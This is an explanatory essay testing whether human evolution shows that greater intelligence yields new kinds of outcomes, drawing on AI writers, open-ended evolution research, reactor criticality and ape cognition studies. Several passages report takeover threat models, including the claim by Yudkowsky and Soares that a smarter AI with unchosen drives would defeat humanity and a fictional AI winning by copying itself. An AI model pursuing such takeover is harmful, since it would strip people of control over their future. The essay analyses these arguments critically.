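# Is the evolution of human intelligence evidence that greater intelligence brings new kinds of outcomes?

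## The argument and the history it rests on

Six or seven million years ago, the ancestors of humans were African apes with brains about the size of a chimpanzee's. They did not write or build cities. In July 1969, two of their descendants walked on the Moon. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent. They argue that one rise in intelligence brought results of a kind no animal had produced before, so a further rise, this time in machines, may do so again. This precedent argument appears in technical papers, popular books and conference talks. The conclusions people draw from it range from a call to take superhuman AI seriously to a forecast that it would kill everyone.

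Few of these writers set the argument out step by step. Written in full, it has four premises.

1. *Novelty.* Humans produce new kinds of outcomes, meaning results that earlier agents could not have reached with more time, numbers or effort.
2. *Cause.* Humans produce them because they are more intelligent than those earlier agents.
3. *Continuation.* The same holds above the human level: an agent sufficiently more intelligent than humans would again produce new kinds of outcomes.
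4. *Transfer.* AI systems would be more intelligent than humans in the sense that mattered in the human case.

The conclusion is that such AI systems would produce new kinds of outcomes.

Novelty and cause concern the past, so psychology and archaeology bear on them directly. Continuation does not follow from them, because a person can accept that intelligence took humans to the Moon and still think that humans have already crossed the only threshold. Transfer could fail even if the other premises hold, since a machine might outdo people at many tasks and still lack whatever ability made the difference for humans. The conclusion does not specify which outcomes would follow or whether they would be welcome. A forecast of catastrophe or abundance needs further premises about what the AI systems would aim at and whether people could control them.

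### What "intelligence" means in the argument

Intelligence here means the ability to predict events and find actions that achieve goals in many different situations. This is close to what the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found in 2007 when they compared definitions from across the cognitive sciences. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) report that those definitions converge on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition doesn't require consciousness or humanlike thought. Muehlhauser and Salamon note, for example, that chess programs pursue a goal very effectively without being conscious.

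If intelligence is just the ability to reach goals, the cause premise is almost the claim that humans can do more because they can do more. The premise has content only if intelligence is a property of minds that we could assess separately from their tools, the knowledge they inherited and the number of other minds helping them.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, denies that intelligence is a single quantity. He thinks of it as many types of cognition, each varying along its own scale. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do. If there were one scale, Kelly argues, we should be able to rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a dolphin from least to most intelligent, but there is no scientific evidence of such a ranking. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.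 If he is right, the claims of continuation and transfer have no definite meaning either.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly by comparing humans with chimpanzees. He wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell thought "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because humans allow it. Humans still decide what happens to species that outperform them on some measures. Kelly's own example of squirrels would show this even if Russell were wrong about chimpanzee memory.

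So the argument doesn't need a single scale, but it does need some rough ordering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described one in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), addressed to a deep-learning researcher who, like Kelly, denies that general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky ordered ways of predicting coin flips from narrow to general. The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession uses the flips so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next flip a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of coming up heads. After a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73 percent coin, and it can also learn a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time.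 If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on one third for heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each flip correctly. Yudkowsky placed Solomonoff induction above the person. It is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run, and it can learn any sequence that a short program generates.

Each predictor in this series does well in a wider range of environments than the one before it, and does only slightly worse elsewhere. The ordering depends on the world having patterns. No rule beats guessing when results are averaged over every logically possible sequence (the "no free lunch" theorem), but the sequences we encounter do have patterns.

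This kind of ordering is clear only across large gaps. It would not rank parrots against dolphins, and Kelly has a point there, but it is probably enough for comparing humans with other apes. His objection is stronger against applying the human precedent to AI, because a system far ahead of people at some types of thinking and behind at others has no obvious place in the ordering. Anyone who wants to apply the precedent to such a system has to know which human abilities led to new kinds of outcomes.

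### The timeline

The dates below are approximate, and specialists dispute several of the older ones.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6–7 million years ago | The human line separates from the line leading to chimpanzees and bonobos |
| 3.3 million years ago | Age of the oldest claimed stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya; the evidence is much firmer from about 2.6 million years ago |
| From about 3 million years ago | Brains grow from about 400 to about 1,350 cubic centimetres, most of the increase falling within the last 2 million years |
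| 1 million to 400,000 years ago | Hominins (species on the human branch) gain control of fire: burnt remains in a South African cave are about a million years old, and signs of regular use become common much later |
| 300,000 years ago | Age of the earliest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco |
| 12,000 years ago | Farming begins in south-west Asia |
| 5,300 years ago | Writing appears in Mesopotamia |
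| 250 years ago | Industrialisation begins in Britain |
| 1957 and 1969 | The first satellite reaches orbit; the first people land on the Moon |

Writers use chimpanzees as a stand-in for the ancestor at the top of the table because that ancestor left few bones and its behaviour can't be observed. The ancestor was not itself a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as humans have since the two lineages split.

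The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a sense of the proportions in his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* If the Earth had come into existence one year ago, he told the audience, the human species would be ten minutes old, and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. (Ten minutes works out at roughly 86,000 years. The Moroccan fossils would make it nearer thirty-five minutes.)

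### Two gaps

People who use the precedent argument often treat two gaps in this timeline as one. The first is between humans and other apes. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and some of its wiring is different. The second is between early and modern *Homo sapiens*, whose biology is nearly the same. The earliest members of the species already had brains within the modern size range, though their braincases were longer and lower than those of people today. Natural selection has made small changes since, such as the ability of many adults to digest milk, but nobody has found a biological change in the last 12,000 years that would account for farming, writing or rockets.

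Nearly all the differences between the achievements of apes and astronauts arose within the history of *Homo sapiens*. The species had already lived through about 96 percent of its history to date when farming began. Cities, writing and the Moon landing all came later, from people with brains much like those of earlier humans who had none of these things. Taken alone, this period is evidence about what time, population growth and cumulative culture (knowledge that each generation improves and passes on) can do for a species whose intelligence stays roughly constant.

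In the same talk, Bostrom showed a graph of world economic output over the last 10,000 years, which is almost flat until it shoots upward at the end. He named technology as the proximate cause of the rise and traced the ultimate cause to minds. He compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He reasoned that the differences between their brains cannot be very complicated, because only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. He concluded that "relatively minor changes" lead from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles.

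That is a sound argument for a limited claim. Chimpanzees have had as many millions of years as humans and have not accumulated technology, so something particular to the human line was necessary for what came later. It was not sufficient, at least not quickly, since people with modern-sized brains lived for a quarter of a million years without farming. If the cause premise means that greater intelligence made new kinds of outcomes possible, the timeline fits it well. The timeline does not support the stronger reading that greater intelligence produces such outcomes by itself and soon.

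Yudkowsky was less careful on this point. In his reply to Chollet, he argued that someone in 1517 who saw the design of a compressor-based air conditioner could not have recognised it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew the law relating temperature and pressure on which it depends. He then said that a "similar but much larger gap" separates a human from a chimpanzee. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017, so the air conditioner example shows what new knowledge can do. It is evidence about greater intelligence only if a difference in intelligence works in the same way as a difference in knowledge, which is the point at issue.

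### Who has used the argument, and for what

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) used evolution to estimate how hard it would be to build an intelligent machine. A human baby, he wrote, is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. He inferred that the hard part might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, but the baby Newton "and better" would add only a small percentage to that cost. Engineers could teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage, meaning far faster progress than any science had yet seen. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and added that his expectations might be wrong.

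In his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (published in 1965), Good (1964) reached the same conclusion by an argument that does not rely on apes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build the machine before 2000, and he expected it to "transform society in an unimaginable way". He was unsure whether this would be good, and wrote that the machine's value would be enormous, "although the sign is uncertain".

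Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, centred his argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993) on the rise of humans. He called the evolutionary past "the best analogy I see". Animals can adapt and invent, he argued, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they test solutions by living or dying. Humans can simulate what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran those simulations even faster would bring a world as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals". He concluded that the old models of human affairs would stop working, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

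Vinge's mechanism is speed, which is hard to reconcile with a later passage in the same essay, where he regarded a merely faster mind as only "weakly" superhuman. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked, plainly expecting the answer no. If a dog gains nothing essential from thinking faster, then speed alone does not explain what separates humans from animals, and faster machines would not by themselves repeat the step from animals to humans. Vinge thought a stronger kind of superhumanity was possible, but he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like.

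In his 2007 MIRI essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses the human precedent to challenge the intuition that an AI without a robot body could do nothing interesting over the internet. He imagines spectators who have watched predators and prey compete through the ages with teeth, claws, shells and venom, and who now look at some soft creatures with weak fingers. The spectators are certain that these creatures will never make steel, because no body can produce the heat it needs, and they find the idea of the creatures altering DNA beyond ridiculous. Yudkowsky also argues that a single ability can lie behind many different achievements: "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire."

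The essay works well against anyone who concludes that an outcome is impossible because they can't imagine a route to it. It gives much less support to a forecast that such an outcome will happen. If the same spectators had been equally dismissive of every other species, they would have been right about the lions and the wolves. In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky again used the precedent defensively, to test arguments that superhuman AI is impossible. He asked why, if the limits of the cleverest people show that no machine could do vastly more, the limits of the cleverest chimpanzees don't show that no human can walk on the Moon.

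Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other to bring the subject to general readers, and he summarised its central comparison in a talk the following year. He said that since everything people have achieved depends on some minor changes to the mind, any further significant change "could have potentially enormous consequences". Chimpanzees are stronger than people, he argued, yet their fate depends more on what people do than on what chimpanzees do, and the fate of humanity "may depend" on a superintelligence in the same way. Bostrom claims only that these outcomes are possible, and the evidence supports that claim. Edoardo Campanella (2024), who makes the comparison with gorillas, is equally cautious. He writes that an intelligence that could marginalise humanity is "as plausible as human evolution itself".

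Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the online supplement *Humanity's Special Power*, the book's first chapter, which has the same title, covers whether machines can become smarter than people and whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart anything can get. These are roughly the questions behind transfer and continuation. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) states that intelligence made humans the dominant species, so a greater intelligence "would surely usurp that title". Yudkowsky and Soares regard the outcome named in their title as an "easy call", just as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without predicting its moves.

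The human precedent alone cannot support their whole argument, which also depends on the claim that present training methods would give AI systems drives that nobody chose and that leave no room for human welfare. They use the precedent to explain why humans would lose the resulting conflict, but even that step does not require it. AI Frontiers reports that the book includes a fictional story in which an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" wins because it can copy itself at will, think faster and work without rest. An AI could win through these advantages of time, numbers and effort without producing a new kind of outcome.

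## What counts as a new kind of outcome

Whether an outcome is of a new kind seems to depend on how people describe it. Described as a journey, a flight from London to New York differs from a sea crossing only in taking hours instead of days, but nothing earlier resembles it when it is described as a machine of several hundred tonnes staying up in the air. Both descriptions are accurate, so if the novelty premise were true under one and false under the other, it would be a claim about vocabulary and not about what intelligence can do.

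Researchers on open-ended evolution, the continual production of novelty by living or simulated systems, have the same difficulty. Banzhaf and colleagues dealt with it in 2016 by defining novelty relative to a model, a description of the states a system can be in. As *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) explains, the simplest novelty in their scheme consists of "new values of existing variables". A greater novelty requires adding variables to the model, and the greatest requires changing the theory behind it. If a model of transport contains only latitude, longitude and speed, a faster ship gives speed a new value, but an aircraft requires the modeller to add altitude. Had the model included altitude from the start, the aircraft would only have given that variable a new value.

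*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) proposes measuring novelty against the model that applied when the system began. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes that otherwise a major transition could count as fundamentally new only the first time, because researchers would then add it to the model. The precedent argument also needs a fixed starting point, but its test must depend less on the choice of model.

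### Three tests

A result passes the *absence* test if nothing like it existed before. It passes the *reach* test if no number of earlier agents could have achieved it, even with unlimited time. It passes the *open-endedness* test if it makes further results possible, with no visible limit.

Absence captures historical firsts. It is easy to pass, and the words "of the sort" bring back the whole problem of description.

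Reach captures a difference in ability, and it needs two stipulations. "Unlimited time" can't include time to evolve, or the ancestral apes would count as having reached the Moon through their descendants. Flukes can't count either, since random movements would eventually produce anything that an ape's hands can assemble. The earlier agents must find the result through their own learning and be able to repeat it. They may also learn from one another as well as their minds allow. This matters because single individuals achieve little: *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* quotes a definition of cumulative culture as behaviour that "no single human individual could invent on their own". The fair comparison is between populations. (Strong uncontainability, Yudkowsky's term for plans an observer would not recognise as workable even if shown them, is a more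 demanding condition than being out of reach.)

Open-endedness concerns what a result leads to. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if what it produces is both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise is endlessly varied but not open-ended, because once viewers have learned that the dots are random, later pictures teach them nothing new.

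The anthropologist Eli Elster gives an example of a new kind of outcome in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*. Chimpanzees that smash nuts with rocks might learn to pick better rocks, but they would eventually reach the limit of what a fist can swing. Tying a stick to the rock would get them past that limit, and handles also improve throwing, cutting and painting. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, similarly distinguishes improving tools that exploit familiar natural phenomena from finding new phenomena to exploit, and attributes the open-endedness of human culture to the search for new phenomena.

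### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to seven examples. The four human achievements in the middle rows have apes as their baseline.

| Result | Earlier agents | Absent before? | Out of reach? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee termite fishing | Earlier apes | Yes | Probably not | No sign of it |
| Beaver dam | Rodents that did not build | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control of fire | Apes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
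| Writing | Apes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccination | Apes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Moon landing | Apes | Yes | Yes | Little, by itself |
| Faster calculator | People with slower calculators | Only if speed is part of the description | Usually not | Not by itself |

Chimpanzees fish for termites by pushing a stem into a mound and pulling it out covered in insects. Some ape must have been the first to do this, so the skill passes the absence test. Whether it passes the reach test depends on how apes come by such skills. *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) defends the hypothesis that ape cultures consist largely or solely of behaviour that apes can develop without copying it. In *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*, chimpanzees that had never seen scooping invented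 it for themselves. If termite fishing is like that, it was within reach of any population of similar apes. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* reports the finding in its title, which is evidence against the general hypothesis. Chimpanzees can therefore learn more than they invent, but this does not show that termite fishing was beyond earlier apes.

The skill has not led to much. According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions. Researchers disagree about whether animal traditions improve at all. *The transition from animal to human culture* describes them as generally not growing more complex, while Morgan and Feldman's *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) concludes that cumulative change is not unique to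 humans. Both papers nevertheless describe human culture as open-ended in a way that animal culture is not.

Morgan puts this strongly, telling SciTechDaily that human culture "never has to stop". The evidence shows only that it hasn't stopped yet. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* models one possible constraint, which is that each generation has to put more effort into acquiring knowledge as it accumulates. Elster lists whether open-endedness has true limits as a question researchers have not answered. This is why the test is worded "without visible limit".

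Beaver dams pass the reach test. Rodents without the beaver's inherited building behaviour would never have dammed a river, no matter how many there were or how long they tried. So evolution often produces results that were beyond an ancestor's reach without any general gain in intelligence. This is consistent with the novelty premise, which is only that humans produce such results, but it shows why the argument also needs the cause premise. Dams fail the open-endedness test, however, since beavers have not gone on to build water mills or canals with locks.

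The Moon landing is the most famous example. No population of apes could have done it, but it led to rather little, and the Apollo missions ended in 1972. The science and engineering behind it, however, are open-ended. Vaccination falls in between. The first vaccine used a new phenomenon, the immune system's ability to learn from a harmless exposure, and later vaccines have extended the same idea to other diseases.

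People with pencils can work out any product that a faster calculator can, so the calculator normally fails the reach test. A deadline can change that result. Extra time doesn't help with a forecast of tomorrow's weather, which is no use next week. Extra people help if they can divide up the arithmetic, but if each step depends on the answer to the previous one, a fast machine can meet a deadline that no crowd could. Likewise, earlier travellers could get to New York, but they couldn't have breakfast in London and arrive the same evening. The result of the reach test therefore depends partly on how the goal is described, but once someone has stated the goal, there is a fact about whether earlier agents could have achieved it.

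Reach is the right test for the precedent argument. The absence test is too weak, since nearly everything passes it. The open-endedness test is stricter than necessary, because a single result that no number of people could produce or prevent would matter even if it led to nothing further. Open-endedness does help explain why writers on AI cite humans rather than beavers as their precedent.

### How a difference of degree produces a difference of kind

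A cause that varies only by degree can have effects that differ in kind. In a nuclear reactor, for example, a small increase in the average number of neutrons per fission that trigger another fission can turn a reaction that dies out into one that sustains itself. One objection to the novelty premise is that human minds are only ape minds with more of everything, so their results should also be more of the same. That conclusion doesn't follow, even if the description of human minds is right.

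When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are lost to other materials. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. One neutron therefore leads on average to *k*ⁿ neutrons after *n* generations. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and the total number of neutrons over all generations is

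1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

That comes to 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. When *k* reaches 1 the sum has no limit, and above 1 the reaction grows by itself.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor by stacking graphite bricks and uranium in layers. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so each layer raised *k* a little. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Henry Smyth's official report on the atomic bomb project, gives the final value as about 1.0006. At that value the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,150 generations, while at 0.9994 it would halve in about as many. So a change in *k* of roughly a tenth of one percent can turn a reaction that dies out into one that sustains itself.

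According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the reactor produced only about half a watt when it crossed the threshold, barely enough for a small light bulb. Smyth adds that with a control rod one centimetre beyond the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double in intensity. A threshold can therefore be crossed long before large effects appear, so the quarter of a million years that *Homo sapiens* spent without farming does not rule out a threshold in the human case, although it is not evidence for one either.

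Alan Turing (1950) applied this picture to minds. An idea that enters a "subcritical" mind produces on average less than one further idea, while in a supercritical mind it may grow into a whole theory. He thought animal minds were very definitely subcritical, but he put most human minds in the same class. His threshold therefore falls within the human population instead of between humans and apes. Turing did not claim the analogy was a convincing argument.

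In *More Is Different*, the physicist P. W. Anderson (1972) argued that large collections of simple parts behave in ways that the parts do not. His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, Anderson wrote, it no longer makes sense to expect inversion. The same laws govern all these molecules, but chemists can treat the sugar as having a permanent left- or right-handed form, which ammonia does not have.

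Anderson concluded that knowing the laws of the parts is not enough to work out the behaviour of the whole. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, 30 years before they explained it. He ended with an exchange in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that they have more money, and Anderson thought both could be right.

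Anderson's examples show that differences in amount can produce new behaviour, but not that this happened with brains. He warned that there "may well be no useful parallel" between simple physical systems and cultural or biological ones. The boundary is also not always sharp. His phase transitions are strictly abrupt only in an infinitely large system, though real transitions come very close to being abrupt.

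The philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *Intellect* (reissued in 2020), says that two things differ in degree if one has more of a property they share, and in kind if one has a property the other lacks. He calls a difference in kind "superficial" if an underlying difference in degree explains it, and "radical" otherwise. The differences between ice, water and steam are superficial because the speed of their molecules explains them. Adler believed that humans differ radically from animals because only humans think in concepts, but he conceded that the difference would be superficial if neurology could explain conceptual thought by differences of degree. The precedent argument requires only a superficial difference, which despite its name can have important practical effects, such as whether a person can walk on a lake or would drown in it.

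Charles Darwin's best-known statement on the subject is therefore consistent with the first premise. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he called the gap between human and animal minds immense, but judged it to be "one of degree and not of kind". Just before this, he imagined an ape that could use stones to break nuts but would admit that it could not make a stone into a tool, much less solve a mathematical problem. Darwin thus held both that the minds differed in degree and that humans could achieve results apes could not. He suggested that powers such as abstraction and self-consciousness could be incidental results of other highly advanced faculties, which in turn came mainly from the continued use of language.

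### The trivial and the substantive reading

On the substantive reading of the precedent argument, greater intelligence brings results that pass the reach test. On the trivial reading, any change in minds brings about something that did not exist before, whether a new dialect of birdsong or the Moon landing. This is true, but it makes the continuation premise hold automatically, and the conclusion then gives no reason to expect more from superhuman AI than from a new calculator.

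On the substantive reading, writing, vaccination and the Moon landing count as new kinds of outcome relative to apes. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can watch an unlimited number of apes for an unlimited time. Chimpanzees have accumulated no technology of their own, and each of the three achievements depends on a long series of earlier ones, beginning with language, that apes lack. Control of fire probably counts too, but this is less certain because it requires fewer earlier steps and hominins with smaller brains than ours may have managed it.

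The result changes if the earlier agents are *Homo sapiens* of 100,000 years ago. People with nearly the same biology later produced all three outcomes, so none of the outcomes passes the reach test against that baseline. The novelty premise is true of the gap between apes and humans, but comparing early humans with modern ones adds no further examples.

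## How human minds differ from those of other apes

The cause premise requires individual human minds to differ from those of other apes enough to produce results that no population of apes could reach. Psychologists agree that humans and other apes think differently but disagree about why. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that only humans can reason about abstract relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human brains handle much more information but have no special faculty. The disagreement matters for the continuation premise. If humans gained a faculty that a mind either has or lacks, there might be little left to gain from it, whereas a general capacity could presumably keep growing.

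### Reasoning about relations

Penn and colleagues accept that animals learn a lot about relations they can perceive, such as which member of a group usually wins fights. Humans can also compare relations even when the things involved look nothing alike. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Penn and colleagues find no good evidence that any other animal makes such comparisons.

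On one account, human minds differ from those of other apes in representing roles separately from the things that fill them. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved one. A mind that represents these roles separately can swap the names, or think about lovers in general, even though lovers share no visible feature. It can also reason about relations themselves. For any transitive relation *R*, such as "taller than", *R*(*a*, *b*) and *R*(*b*, *c*) imply *R*(*a*, *c*), whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are. A baboon may know its own mother and recognise other mothers by how they behave, but on this account it does not grasp that a grandmother is the mother of a parent.

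Several animals have passed tests that seem to require this ability. In relational matching, an animal sees a sample pair and then chooses which of two other pairs has the same relation between its items. If the sample is AA, the right choice is BB rather than CD, and if the sample is EF, the right choice is GH rather than JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed it with larger displays. *A reconstruction theory of relational schema induction* reports that bees do better than chance on pairs they have never seen, and suggests that a grasp of abstract relations may be widespread.

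Penn and colleagues think the animals estimate how varied the sample is and choose the display that is about equally varied. One measure of variety is Shannon entropy. For *n* pictures that are all different, it equals log₂ *n* bits, which is 4 bits for sixteen pictures and 1 bit for two. For identical pictures it is always 0. In an experiment by Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned to match displays of sixteen pictures, and the experimenters then cut the sample to two pictures. This made little difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the pictures were the same but fell to chance when they were different. Judging by variety would produce this result, because 1 bit is harder to tell from 0 than 4 bits are. The experiment tested only two baboons, but the result is hard to explain if they had a concept of "different" that applied to two pictures as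 well as to sixteen.

The three psychologists use LISA, a computer model by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, to show how a brain could use timing to keep roles and fillers apart. LISA represents "John loves Mary" by firing the units for "John" together with those for "lover" and, at a different moment, the units for "Mary" together with those for "loved one". If "Mary" fires with "lover" and "John" with "loved one" instead, the same units represent "Mary loves John". LISA adds this timing mechanism to a simpler system for long-term storage, which may be roughly what other animals have. Because LISA was so difficult to build, Penn and colleagues conclude that the human ability is unlikely to be a by-product of a larger brain.

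That inference is weak because a large network may be able to learn without difficulty what engineers find hard to design by hand. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that in speech recognition, chess and computer vision, general methods with more computing power overtook systems whose representations were designed for the task. They add that researchers dispute whether such networks reason as people do.

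Other psychologists question how deep the gap is. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, Suddendorf (2008) argues that the gap looks sharp because every species closely related to humans is extinct. Penn and colleagues' claim is about living species, and they agree that the ability evolved in small steps. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggests that animals might show more relational thought if they had the experiences that prepare children for it.

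### More capacity without a new faculty

Cantlon and Piantadosi use "information capacity" to mean the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. If their theory is right, animals should partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, and humans should do better than animals even on simple tasks that require no special faculty.

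In one task, the animal finds food by choosing the odd object out of three. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons still did no better than chance after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 203 trials, and six-year-olds needed 96. Memory for pictures differs even more. People can remember more than 2,500 new pictures after a session of about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

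These figures probably exaggerate the difference in capacity, because people can name what they see and may have learned similar games before. The gap was much smaller when the task was to tap a series of locations in the right order, which is harder to put into words. Baboons were consistently above chance with three or four locations, and humans with up to six.

The theory also risks being circular. Cantlon and Piantadosi concede that capacity is hard to measure directly and may vary with the material, so that a species could have more of it for objects than for social situations. If researchers can decide how much capacity a task requires after seeing which animals pass, they can explain any result, so the theory needs a measure of capacity that doesn't depend on the tasks.

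### Counting neurons

The number of neurons is the most promising candidate for explaining how human minds differ from those of other apes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates it by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception, planning and language. Estimates for the chimpanzee cortex are less than half as high.

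In rodents, larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons. A rodent brain would have to weigh about 35 kilograms to contain 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. In primates, larger brains have roughly the same density of neurons as smaller ones. The human brain is in this respect a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's but has only about a third as many neurons in its cortex.

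This fits the capacity theory well, except that Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the human advantage to denser neurons, whereas Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that humans have more neurons at an ordinary primate density. The counts do not refute the relational theory, because they don't measure how neurons are wired. A scaled-up primate brain could still contain a new circuit, although Cantlon and Piantadosi report that geneticists have found no evidence of one for relational reasoning or language.

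Comparisons among other primates are also evidence for a general ability. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of 62 species by Reader and colleagues, in which a single factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation in five behaviours, including tool use, innovation and social learning. Absolute brain size predicts primates' performance better than brain size relative to body size.

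Extending such trends to humans is riskier. Beran and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, related skull capacity to a score for flexible learning in twelve groups of primates:

score = 0.05 × capacity in cubic centimetres − 7.2.

This gives about 13 for a brain of 400 cubic centimetres and 60 for one of 1,350. It also puts Neanderthals level with or above modern humans, which nobody can check.

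### From two items to four

Cantlon and Piantadosi also have to explain how more capacity could produce an ability that looks new. Consider the sentence "The boy the dog chased fell." The listener has to match "dog" with "chased", and "boy" with "fell" at the other end of the sentence. Suppose a mind can hold only two words at a time. After hearing "boy" and "dog", it has to drop "boy" to make room for "chased". When it hears "fell", it no longer remembers "boy" and may conclude that the dog fell. A mind with room for four words can make both matches. The smaller mind can still understand "The dog barked and the boy fell", because it can finish with the dog before it hears about the boy.

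The same limit applies to learning rules. Nobody can see the repetition in ABAB from AB or ABA alone. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that generates a sequence. For very short sequences, no program is shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner can only memorise it. Once the learner can hold more than four or five items, it can begin to find shorter programs, and with them rules that extend to new cases.

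An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four terms. A mind that can hold only two items at once can compare the dog with the wolf, but has to forget both before it compares the cat with the cougar. If it can store each result as a single label, "wild relative", it can hold both results and see that they are the same. Chimpanzees trained with tokens for "same" and "different" do better at comparing relations, which suggests that symbols can partly make up for limited capacity. However, the label omits details, such as which animal was the wild one.

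One bonobo's understanding of English shows a similar limit. It could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", but it had difficulty with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has two objects and a recipient. The bonobo's utterances stayed at an average of 1.15 units of meaning throughout nine months of testing, while the average for a child with similar language experience rose from 1.91 to 3.19.

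People soon reach a limit too. Most lose track of "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has three nouns to match with three verbs. The step from two items to four is therefore one of a series, though it is probably less tidy than the example suggests. Cantlon and Piantadosi say children become able to use four-item rules between the ages of three and five, but also cite a timetable that puts four-term relations at age eleven.

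They also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed memory could recognise. But human and ape brains both have a fixed memory, so the theorem does not distinguish between them.

### Apes and people on the same tests

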